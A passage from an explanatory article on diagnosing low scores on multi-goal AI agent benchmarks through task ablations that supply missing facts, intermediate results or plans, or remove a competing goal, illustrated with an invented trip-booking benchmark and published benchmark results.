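# Diagnosing low benchmark scores by supplying missing inputs and removing competing goals

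## What a low score on a benchmark with several goals can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare AI models or to track one model as it changes. Each task may have a single goal, such as adding numbers correctly, or several at once. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), for example, an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) plans a trip for a group of people who each have their own constraints, must-sees and dislikes. A second language model then grades the plan on several dimensions.

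A low score on a benchmark with several goals doesn't show why the model did badly. The model may have lacked a fact, or a second goal may have interfered with the first. Researchers can look for the cause by running the same tasks again with one change. They can either give the model information it was meant to find or infer, or remove a goal that may be interfering.

### From several goals to one number

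The simplest way to combine goals is to average their scores. A weighted sum generalises the average: with K goals, scores s₁ to s_K between 0 and 1, and weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, the total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

Under the strictest rule, all-or-nothing scoring, a model earns a point on a task only if it meets every goal. A model that meets each of five independent goals 90% of the time would therefore pass only about 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵).

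*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports both an all-or-nothing success rate and a partial-credit score. Its benchmark puts a simulated robot in a kitchen where it has to find things out before it can act. An episode succeeds only if every goal condition holds when the robot presses a submit button. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23.2% of episodes, but its average progress towards the goals was 48.0%. One task involves sorting cubes by the marks on their unseen faces, and a single cube in the wrong bin fails the whole episode. On that task, the model succeeded in 30% of episodes and its average progress was 74.8%.

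Averaging has the opposite problem, since a good result on one goal makes up for a bad result on another, and the ranking of models depends on how much each goal counts. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had models infer from a trader's past bets on a prediction market which side the trader would end up on and how concentrated the final holding would be. When the models were given a written profile of each trader, GPT-5.4 got the side right most often, at 73.2% against 71.2% for the small open model Gemma 3 12B. But Gemma's average error on the concentration was less than half as large (0.08 against 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1).

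### An invented example: the booking assistant

This benchmark and its numbers are invented. In each of its 200 tasks, an assistant books a trip for one user. Each task includes a record of the user's past choices and a list of new offers. The primary goal is to book the best trip for the user, which depends on their value of time, meaning the dollars they would pay to save an hour of travel. No task states this value, so the assistant has to infer it from the past choices. The secondary goal is to write a summary of the booking in a fixed format.

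If a trip costs p dollars and takes t hours, and the user values an hour at v dollars, the best trip is the one with the lowest p + vt. Suppose the record shows that a user once paid $70 more to save two hours, and refused to pay $135 more to save three. The user then values an hour at between $35 and $45; assume $40. A new task offers a seven-hour trip for $140 and a four-hour trip for $230. At $40 an hour, the totals are $420 and $390, so the faster trip is better. An assistant that assumed $20 an hour would get $280 and $310, and book the slower trip. The task is fair because the record contains enough information to settle the choice.

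These elements are realistic. Value of time is a standard quantity in transport research. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) describes a set of route choices in which the average price of a saved hour ranges from $9.70 to $48.50. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to estimate the same quantity, in Swiss francs, from a short profile of a traveller.

The assistant books the best trip in 72 of the 200 tasks, or 36%. This is its primary score, the score on the goal whose failure needs explaining. The checker computes it from the booking, so a badly formatted summary cannot lower it directly. The format also doesn't restrict the choice of trip, and a competent assistant could fully meet both goals on every task.

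Keeping the primary score separate matters because an average can hide large differences in it. If the assistant wrote every summary correctly, its 36% on choosing trips would still give it an equal-weight average of 68% across the two goals. An assistant that scored 68% on both would have the same average, despite being nearly twice as good at choosing trips.

### The causes that one low score can hide

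Six explanations could lie behind the 36%:

- The assistant lacks a fact. Perhaps it never opened the record of past choices.
- It has the record but fails to infer the value of time from it, or infers a wrong one.
- It has the right value and cannot use it, for example because it gets the sum of price and time wrong.
- The summary disturbs the choice of trip, although the assistant could have managed both (interference).
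- The assistant gives up some of one goal to serve another because the two conflict (a trade-off). The invented benchmark excludes this by design, but a benchmark that asked for the cheapest trip and also the fastest would not.
- The assistant did nothing wrong, and the fault lies in the scorer, the task or the software around the model.

Failures to get information and failures to use it are both common. Liu and colleagues, who warn that an overall success rate cannot isolate one capability, traced the failures of their three strongest models to the earliest error that the model did not repair. In 43 to 46% of failures, depending on the model, the model had not explored far enough to find the necessary evidence. In another 23 to 31%, the evidence was in view and the model made the wrong decision. Physical slips made up 18 to 21%, and in the remaining 7 to 13% an action worked but upset something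 else that the task needed. These categories are coarse because evidence counts as seen once it appears in any camera image that the model received. "Wrong decision" therefore covers both a model that misread a label and a model that read it correctly and ignored it.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for a language model that diagnoses failed runs. The model must check whether the agent had retrieved the information by the time it made its mistake. Checking only that the information existed somewhere in the system wouldn't help, because it nearly always did. For the booking assistant, this means checking whether it had read the record, not just whether the record was in the database.

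An assistant that fails to infer the user's preferences will still book something, and its errors may not be random. *PriceBench* (2026) used 3,600 choices between New York hotels to estimate 28 language models' own tastes, and found that the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences over price and quality. Such a model might apply its own taste instead of the user's, and the result could look like a considered choice.

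The evidence on second goals is harder to interpret. *MASBench* (2026) is a benchmark for groups of agents that each see only part of the situation. In a sample of 40 failed reasoning tasks, 16 answers were incomplete, 11 were incorrect and 11 broke the required format; in the other two tasks, the agents had drifted from their instructions. The 11 format violations are failures on the format goal, but they are not evidence of whether the format requirement interfered with the agents' work by causing wrong answers elsewhere. The incomplete answers are also ambiguous, because the labels don't distinguish between information that was unavailable, badly passed on between agents, or left out at the last step.

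A low score can also come from faults in the benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software, all recorded as failures by five benchmarks. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery data. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often benchmarks pass runs that failed.

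The test set-up can change a score as much as a real difference between models would. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one open model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. The packages were measuring different things under the same benchmark name. One compared the likelihoods of whole answers, while another compared the likelihoods of the letters A to D.

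Some runs fail before the model has had a real chance to attempt the task. *Mingbird* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its actions. With a two-billion-parameter model, 31 of the 54 test cells for the three rival harnesses scored zero, and 53 stopped within the first two minutes of a ninety-minute allowance. A reader who saw only the scores would have blamed the model.

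An obvious remedy is to read the logs. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises people who build tasks to do this and to check whether each failed task was hard or merely unfair, with thin instructions or overly aggressive tests. This works well for finding broken tasks but less well for finding out why a model failed. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two language models independently labelled every run. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.71 on whether the recorded failure was genuine and 0.41 on its cause.

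A more fundamental limit is that a log only records what the assistant did when the value of time was hidden and it had a summary to write. To find out what it would have done if it had been given the value, or if it had no summary to write, we have to run it again with that change.

### Ablation of the task

From here on, an ablation means rerunning a benchmark on the same model with one thing in the task changed. The resulting change in score can be evidence about why the model failed.

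In most machine-learning papers, an ablation study removes part of a model or system and measures how much worse the rest performs. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, did this to three models that locate objects in images. They set random portions of the weights in chosen components to zero. In one model, zeroing half the weights in a single type of component cut the score for locating objects by 39 percentage points. This experiment shows how much the model depends on a component, but it doesn't show whether a task failed because a fact was missing.

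The word "ablation" comes from brain research. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) recounts that scientists have removed or destroyed brain tissue to learn its function for over two hundred years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word into computing in the mid-1970s, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Those systems combined many sources of knowledge, and even their builders could not always tell what each source contributed.

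Earlier work has also used the term "ablation" for changing the task instead of the system. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes ablating a model's input by removing one feature, where a sharp fall in performance indicates that the feature mattered. The same method can show that a model is using information it should not use. One study that the overview cites masked the foreground of its images to check that a classifier was not relying on the background.

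The word fits even less well when the experimenter supplies a missing input, since this adds something to the task. The addition removes the model's need to find or infer the input. In the booking example, the experimenter writes the user's value of time into the task, so the model no longer has to infer it from past choices.

### The four conditions

There are two possible changes to the booking tasks, and the experimenter can make either, both or neither. That gives four conditions:

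| Condition | Primary score | User's value of time | Summary in the fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Y(0,0) | Hidden; the assistant infers it | Required |
| Supplied-input | Y(1,0) | Stated in the task | Required |
| Goal-removed | Y(0,1) | Hidden; the assistant infers it | Not requested |
| Combined | Y(1,1) | Stated in the task | Not requested |

Y(i,g) is the primary score, the share of the 200 tasks in which the assistant books the best trip. The index i is 1 if the experimenter supplies the input and 0 otherwise. The index g is 1 if the experimenter removes the secondary goal and 0 otherwise. The baseline score, from the benchmark as designed, is Y(0,0) = 72/200 = 0.36.

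Statisticians call this layout a factorial design. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes the same kind of design for the evaluation system around a model, including prompting methods and decoding parameters (the settings that control how a model picks its words). It found that evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%, so the booking experiment has to keep all such choices the same in every condition, along with the model, the 200 tasks and the checker. The checker checks only the trip, even when the assistant has no summary to write.

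Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) is the gain over the baseline from telling the assistant the user's value of time while it still has to write the summary, and Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) is the gain from dropping the summary while the value stays hidden. Neither gain is enough to predict Y(1,1), because an assistant that doesn't know the user's value of time may gain nothing from dropping the summary, but gain a lot from dropping it once it knows the value.

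## Supplying the facts and parameters a model was meant to find

The information effect is the gain in the primary score, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), from telling the model something it was meant to find or infer. Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change other things, so much of the work is showing that the information itself produced the gain.

### Running the ablation

The experimenter first chooses which fact or parameter to supply. The benchmark's author must know its true value, and the original tasks must contain enough evidence for a competent model to find it. The user's value of time meets both conditions.

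The true value then goes into the prompt in one plain sentence, such as "This user values an hour of travel time at $40." The sentence shouldn't add advice such as "A faster trip is therefore often worth paying for," which would help even an assistant that ignored the number.

Everything else stays the same, including the record of past choices, even though it now looks redundant. Deleting it would also shorten the task, so a change in score could come from either the supplied information or the shorter task.

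Finally, the experimenter runs and scores the tasks again. Suppose the assistant now books the best trip in 124 of the 200 tasks, or 62%. The information effect is then 62% − 36% = 26 percentage points.

Comparing the two runs task by task might show that the assistant gained 58 tasks and lost 6 it had previously got right. The losses could be due to chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random, or the new sentence could have distracted the assistant. Running each condition several times shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

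The residual gap is the difference between the best possible score and the score after the ablation, here 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. In the 76 tasks that make up this gap, the assistant had the right value and still booked the wrong trip, so these failures must have another cause.

An assistant can fail one task for two reasons, so these numbers don't measure the share of failures due to each. An assistant that can neither infer the value nor add up a total will fail whether or not the prompt states the value. That failure adds nothing to the information effect, although the missing value was also an obstacle.

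### Planning with hidden facts

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of ablation on planning problems in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and similar fields. The agent receives a short request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. An operator, the person who wants the plan, knows the current situation. In a task about shared rides, for instance, the records list 11:40 as the deadline for vehicle 1 to return to the depot, but the operator knows the deadline is 10:00.

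The agent can learn this only by asking. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object. For example, the agent learns of the 10:00 deadline if it asks when vehicle 1 is due back, but gets no useful reply if it asks "Any other constraints?"

In the main experiments, a language model played the operator. Tang and colleagues had calibrated it on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the part, because people volunteered less information than an uncalibrated model did. When replying to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the uncalibrated model.

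A plan that breaks a rule of the true problem is infeasible and has a loss of 1. Any other plan has a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. Where the aim is to keep costs down,

loss = min(1, (f − z) / |z|),

where f is the cost of the plan and z is the cost of the best plan. A plan that costs $110 when the best costs $100 has a loss of 0.1.

In the supplied-input condition, the agent receives every hidden fact with the request and submits a single plan. Tang and colleagues compared this plan with the agent's first plan in the interactive condition, before the operator had reacted to anything. The timing matters because a rejection gives the agent information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task on average, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once it could revise rejected plans.

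| Model | Questions per task | Loss, facts hidden | Loss, all facts given | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Tang and colleagues call this difference the asking gap. It is the information effect with its sign reversed, since a lower loss is better. Depending on the model, 58% to 98% of first plans were infeasible when the facts were hidden, compared with 5% to 28% when all the facts were given.

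The asking gap does not rank models by how well they ask, because a model that can't solve a problem gains little from being given the facts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest gap mainly because it did worst of the four when given every fact, with a loss of 0.59 on 17 of the larger tasks. The figures also come from a single run of each task. The 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's loss with the facts hidden runs from 0.46 to 0.74, which is well above its loss of 0.03 with the facts given but overlaps with the intervals for two of the other models.

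Tang and colleagues planted look-alike facts to test whether the models asked about the right things. A look-alike has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object, and the best plan is the same whether or not the look-alike is true. They confirmed this for each look-alike with a solver, a program that searches for the best plan mathematically. In the shared-ride task, the look-alike is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40.

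An agent that reasoned about its plan would ask about vehicle 1, while an agent that asked about everything would learn both deadlines equally often. Before their first plan, the three models that asked regularly had learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. On the 17 larger tasks, this weak preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

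The look-alikes also make the supplied-input condition fairer. Only 131 of the 235 hidden facts affect the best plan once the agent knows all the others, so an agent that receives the full list still has to work out which facts matter.

### Separating the facts from the conversation

Giving an agent every fact at the start supplies missing knowledge, but it also removes the need to choose questions and to keep track of answers over a long dialogue. The asking gap combines all three effects.

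Tang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, of 24 tasks, that kept the operator. The operator gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash every fact in the first message and could still reject its plans. Only one or two of the first plans were infeasible, depending on the simulated operator, compared with 14 or 16 when the agent had to ask. So the operator's presence doesn't explain the difference. But the agent had nothing left to ask and hardly used the conversation. The instructions about revisions also differed between the conditions, and the operator's instructions still described the facts as private.

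In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) separately measured how much the conversation itself lowers performance. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, for tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics. One problem is to find how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. The user volunteers the facts, so the model never has to work out what to ask.

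Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average on the split version than on the original instruction given all at once. The split version also changed the wording, which could have lowered scores by itself. To check, Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the reworded pieces as a bulleted list in one prompt. Scores were then 95.1% of those on the original instructions, so the rewording explained only a small part of the drop.

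Missing information doesn't explain the rest, because a model that hadn't solved the problem kept receiving facts until it had them all. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, guessed at details they didn't yet have, and then relied on their own wrong answers.

Another condition added a last turn that restated every fact. On four of the six task types, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the bulleted list with no prior conversation. The last message contained the same facts in both cases, so the earlier turns probably account for the remaining 14 points. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

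A similar condition, in which the operator volunteers the facts one at a time without waiting for questions, could divide the asking gap into two parts. The difference in score between this condition and the interactive one would show how much the model loses by having to ask, and the difference between this condition and the full list would show how much it loses by receiving the facts over a conversation instead of all at once.

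Tang and colleagues did not run this condition, but their results suggest that the conversation was the smaller problem. GPT-6.1 Sol was missing about half of the relevant facts when it made its first plans. GLM-5.3 Flash, which barely had a conversation, had the largest gap.

The booking assistant doesn't have to question anyone, but it does have to open the record of past choices and infer the value of time from it. Stating the value removes both steps. To measure the effect of each, the experimenter can paste the past choices into the prompt without stating the value. Suppose the assistant then books the best trip in 88 tasks, or 44%. Of the 26 points in the information effect, 8 would come from removing the need to open the record and 18 from removing the need to infer the value.

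### Stating an interest rate or a number of attempts

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on economic decisions. In its three benchmarks, a model buys supplies, assigns workers to tasks or sets prices for up to 100 rounds, and has to learn hidden parameters by trial and error. The paper also includes "litmus tests", which measure which goal a model favors when goals conflict and no single answer is correct.

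In one litmus test, the model chooses, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. If the user's annual interest rate is r, with continuous compounding, waiting T years is worthwhile only if the later sum exceeds 100e^(rT) dollars. At 5%, the cut-off for one year is $105.13. The ordinary version of the test gives no rate, and the choices of 16 models implied rates from 3.8% to 11.4%. When the prompt included the user's rate, the 15 models Fish and colleagues tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time on amounts close to the cut-off.

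The information effect can't be calculated for this experiment because the baseline has no score, as neither choice is wrong until the prompt states a rate. The small residual gap still shows that the models could apply a rate once the prompt stated it, so bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain most of the spread in the implied rates.

In the purchasing benchmark, some models kept submitting the same plans instead of trying new ones. In another experiment, Fish and colleagues tested whether this was because the models hadn't been told they had 100 attempts. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, how many attempts it would get and how to look up the current attempt number. They also ran a version explaining that only its best plan would count.

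| Difficulty | Baseline: exploration (score) | Number of attempts stated | Attempts and scoring rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.27 (62.3) | 0.23 (47.3) | 0.28 (50.3) |
| Medium | 0.46 (37.9) | 0.26 (20.3) | 0.29 (20.4) |
| Hard | 0.35 (35.5) | 0.41 (18.6) | 0.52 (11.1) |

Exploration here means the share of submitted plans that differed from each other. It rose on the hard tasks but fell on the medium ones, so not knowing the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. Scores fell by 12 to 24 points in all six comparisons, though Fish and colleagues did not find the fall statistically significant, with only 12 instances at each level. Still, supplying a true and relevant fact may lower scores.

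### Supplying one preference or the whole persona

A task usually depends on only one or two of a user's many preferences, so an experimenter can supply all of them or just the relevant ones. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tried both in *AdaptArena*. In their 480 tasks, an agent acts for one of ten invented users on a shopping site, a discussion forum or a map. Each user has twelve preferences, such as driving instead of cycling. The task instructions leave these out, so the agent normally has to infer them from recordings of the user's earlier sessions.

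Shin and colleagues first checked that this was possible. Two people looked through 60 of the recordings and identified the right preference in 86% of cases on average. They then compared agents with different amounts of help:

| Model | No user information | Preference inferred from recordings | All twelve preferences stated | Only the relevant preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
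| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.0% | 56.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 12.7% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9% | 11.7% | 41.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.0% | 11.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 7.3% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

The last column adds no information, since the full list in the column before it already includes the relevant preference. The models scored 15 to 21 points higher because they no longer had to pick it out. If the experimenter had skipped the full list and supplied only the relevant preference, the measured effect of supplying information would have included this gain.

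The booking experiment has the same weakness. The experimenter could measure it by listing the value of time with the user's favourite seat, preferred airline and other true details that don't affect the choice.

The large gains from stating the preferences don't measure how well the agent itself can infer them. The software selected which recordings to use, and it included the right one only 72% of the time. A separate small model, GPT-5 nano, then summarized the preference from those recordings for the agent. The scores in the second column therefore reflect mistakes by both the software and GPT-5 nano.

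The ablation is still needed even when we can identify the tasks where the agent inferred the right preference. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 47% of those tasks, compared with 83% of tasks when the prompt stated the preference. This is surprising, because tasks where the inference succeeded should if anything be easier. The inferred preferences may have been vaguer than the stated ones, or the language model that judged whether the agent had followed the right preference may have been too lenient. Either would make the 47% a poor guide to what the agent can do when it definitely has the preference.

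### When the information cannot settle the answer

The remaining gap depends on the best possible score. That score is 100% for the booking tasks, because the record determines every choice, but it may be lower for predictions about real people.

In the prediction-market benchmark by Yang and colleagues, accuracy at predicting which side a trader would end up on was 53.1% with no information about the trader's past. GPT-5.4 reached 70.8% when given the trader's recent history and 73.2% when given a written profile. It may have missed the remaining 27% because the information was badly presented, or because the information wasn't enough to determine the answer however it was presented.

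Presentation matters in some cases. When a profile replaced the recent history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error on the concentration of the final holding fell from 0.25 to 0.08. But profiles were worse for predicting a single transaction. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether a trader would buy or sell 69.1% of the time from a profile and 75.4% from recent history. The two formats may not contain exactly the same information, so content could explain part of the difference.

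If a model scores much higher with one format than another, at least some of its failures with the weaker format were not due to a lack of ability. If it scores about the same with every format, the trader's past may not determine the answer. This is only weak evidence, though, because the model might fail to use the information in any format.

An experimenter needs an independent estimate of the best possible score to tell how much of the residual gap the model could have avoided. The solver provides one for the planning tasks, and the two people who studied the recordings provide a rough one for the tasks about web users. Without an estimate, the experimenter can still report the information effect.

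### Checking what the supplied value did

The stated value of time could raise the booking score for the wrong reason. It might give away the answer, or it might only remind the assistant that time matters. It could also fail to raise the score because the assistant never used it. Three variations of the added sentence help to tell these apart:

| Added sentence | Expected result if the value itself produced the gain | Result that would cast doubt on this |
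|---|---|---|
| A wrong value: $20 instead of $40 | The assistant books the trips that are best at $20 | The score stays near 62% |
| An irrelevant fact of equal length | The score stays near 36% | The score rises towards 62% |
| A less precise value: between $35 and $45 | The score stays near 62% | The score falls towards 36% |

**The less precise value** tests for answer leakage, where the input lets the assistant find the answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require. Suppose the script that generated the tasks had priced every correct offer at a multiple of the user's value of time. An assistant that knew the exact value, $40 an hour, could look for a multiple of 40 and ignore the travel times. A range removes this clue but leaves enough information to choose. In the earlier example, the faster trip costs $90 more and saves three hours, so it is better for anyone who values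 an hour at more than $30. The experimenter has to confirm that the range is also enough to decide the other tasks.

A much vaguer sentence, such as "This user cares about time," is also worth trying. If it raises the score as much as the exact value does, the tasks probably don't require the assistant to weigh time against money, perhaps because the faster trip is nearly always correct. The interest-rate test by Fish and colleagues avoids this problem by varying the rate and keeping the amounts close to the cut-off. An offer of $106 in a year is worth waiting for at 5% but not at 6%, so a general preference for waiting wouldn't be enough.

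**The irrelevant fact** tests whether any extra sentence would have helped. For example, "This user paid $40 a night for their last hotel" is about as long as the sentence that states the value of time, and it contains the same number. Fish and colleagues ran a similar check by adding the user's name to the version of their test without a stated interest rate. They tried 36 names on six models. The name had no significant effect on the implied interest rates, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. A name is shorter than a statement about interest rates, so the lengths don't match exactly.

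**The wrong value** tests whether the assistant uses the number or only responds to the reminder. The sentence still draws attention to the value of time, but an assistant that relies on the number will book the wrong trip in many tasks. If the score stays near 62%, the reminder alone may have led the assistant to open the record and work out the right value.

Supplying the wrong value also shows whether the assistant uses the input. Shin and colleagues similarly gave agents the recordings of a different user, chosen to have contradictory preferences. The success rates of three models fell to between 7.5% and 9.0%, about the same as with no user information. The original gains therefore depended on having the right user's recordings. But the low scores don't show whether the agents followed the wrong preferences or ignored them. To find out, one would have to count how often the agents did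 what the wrong preferences called for.

Agents may not use the information they are given. When a task depended on how a user liked to filter products, the right recording was among those selected 75% of the time, but the agents' behaviour matched the preference in only 3.3% of cases. An experimenter who assumed that the agents had used the information would conclude that it didn't matter.

Even supplying a wrong value can leave some doubt. If the booking assistant doesn't use the $20 figure, it may have ignored it, or checked it against the record and rightly rejected it. The log can help distinguish the two, because an assistant that rejected the figure should have opened the record and used a different value in its calculation.

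## Supplying intermediate results, plans and solutions

Once the booking assistant knows the user's value of time, it still has to decide how to compare the offers, work out the totals and make the booking. An experimenter can also supply the correct result of any of these steps and see how well the assistant does the rest.

### Cutting a task into stages

Many tasks have four stages: the model finds the relevant evidence, infers what it needs to know, plans what to do, and executes the plan. An experimenter can test the later stages by putting the correct output of an earlier stage into the prompt. Any remaining failure should then come from one of those later stages.

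The booking experiment already has two such insertions, the past choices and the value of time. Suppose the experimenter adds two more:

| Added to the prompt | Work left for the assistant | Best trip booked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | Find, infer, plan, execute | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| The past choices | Infer, plan, execute | 88 (44%) |
| The value of time | Plan, execute | 124 (62%) |
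| The value of time and the method (lowest p + vt wins) | Execute | 134 (67%) |
| The value of time, the method and the total for every offer | Pick the lowest total and book that trip | 190 (95%) |

Telling the assistant the method lets it solve only 10 more tasks, so it usually knew how to compare trips already. Supplying the totals as well lets it solve another 56, so its main remaining problem was arithmetic. It still failed the last 10 tasks, even though it only had to pick the lowest total and book that trip, perhaps because it misused the booking software.

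Each successive insertion leaves less to test. The last one nearly supplies the answer, because picking the lowest total requires no understanding of time or money. The gain from each insertion also depends on the order of the insertions.

This method assumes that the stages are separable, meaning that the assistant adds up the totals equally well whether it inferred the value of time or read it in the prompt. If studying the past choices at length makes it add less accurately, stating the value would also improve its arithmetic, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the whole gain came from removing inference errors.

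The method also assumes that the model can work from a result it did not produce. An assistant given the figure of $40 an hour in the prompt may misunderstand, distrust or ignore it, because it has not worked through what the figure means by inferring it from the record.

### Testing execution alone

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the model all the knowledge and the plan a task requires, so the model only has to execute the plan. The task is a simplified version of the work of an agent that books flights, which repeatedly looks something up and combines it with what it already has. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is a list of words, which the model receives one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number and reports the running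 total. If "chair" is 30 and "apple" is −12, the correct answers after those two words are 30 and 18.

A simple model shows why long tasks are hard even when each step is easy. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. This probability falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

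steps. For s = 0.5, a model that is right 99% of the time lasts 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time lasts 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a single step therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. This is the illusion in the paper's title, because a benchmark of short tasks would show hardly any progress.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

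A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but accuracy started higher and fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors don't explain the fall.

The fall could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes earlier in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

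Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the conversation. This makes the effect of any insertion harder to interpret. A correct intermediate result gives the model a value, but it also replaces any wrong result the model would have produced. Some of the gain may come from keeping that error out of the conversation.

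Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

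### Whether the stages are separable

Sinha and colleagues tested each part of the running-sum task separately. In one version the model only looked up numbers, and in another it only added two numbers. The models were almost perfect at both, even over many turns. In a third version, the model received each number directly and kept the running total. Accuracy declined slowly over the turns but stayed well above accuracy on the full task.

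An experimenter who tested only lookup and addition would have found nothing wrong, because the difficulty was keeping track of the total while looking up the next number, and neither test required that. Passing a separate test of each stage therefore doesn't guarantee success at the whole task.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested separability using 736 questions that come with documents that may disagree, be out of date or not answer the question. They trained four open models to work in three stages: judge each document, name the type of conflict between the documents, then answer or decline to answer. They then supplied correct notes on each document, a correct label for the conflict, or both.

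For the trained models, correct notes improved every measure of whether the documents supported the answer's claims and whether the answer cited those documents. The correct label improved only one score, by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score measures whether the answer treats the disagreement as that type of conflict requires. On every measure, the effect of supplying both the notes and the label differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 0.010. Mishra and colleagues take this as support for treating the stages as separable.

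The evidence for this is weak, however. The effect of the label is smaller than 0.034, the margin below which Mishra and colleagues treat score differences as uninformative. The score rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.039) if the nine were independent. But they all used the same questions, and some used the same model. The score also came from a panel of language models that agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa = 0.41).

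The near-perfect addition also doesn't prove much. Even if the notes had made the label completely redundant, the combined effect would have been only 0.013 less than the sum of the separate effects, hardly more than the discrepancy Mishra and colleagues found acceptable. On the measures that the label did not affect, the effects would add up almost automatically. This kind of test is informative only when both insertions have large effects.

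Some parts of a task, such as talking to a user, go on throughout it rather than forming a separate stage. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built 114 phone-support tasks that depend on such conversation. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer, played by a language model, can change settings on the phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to get the customer to turn airplane mode off.

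They compared this ordinary condition with two others. In the no-user condition, the agent operates the phone itself. In the given-plan condition, the customer still operates the phone, but the agent starts with the full list of actions that solve the problem, both its own and the customer's. The agent only has to carry out its own actions and guide the customer through the rest.

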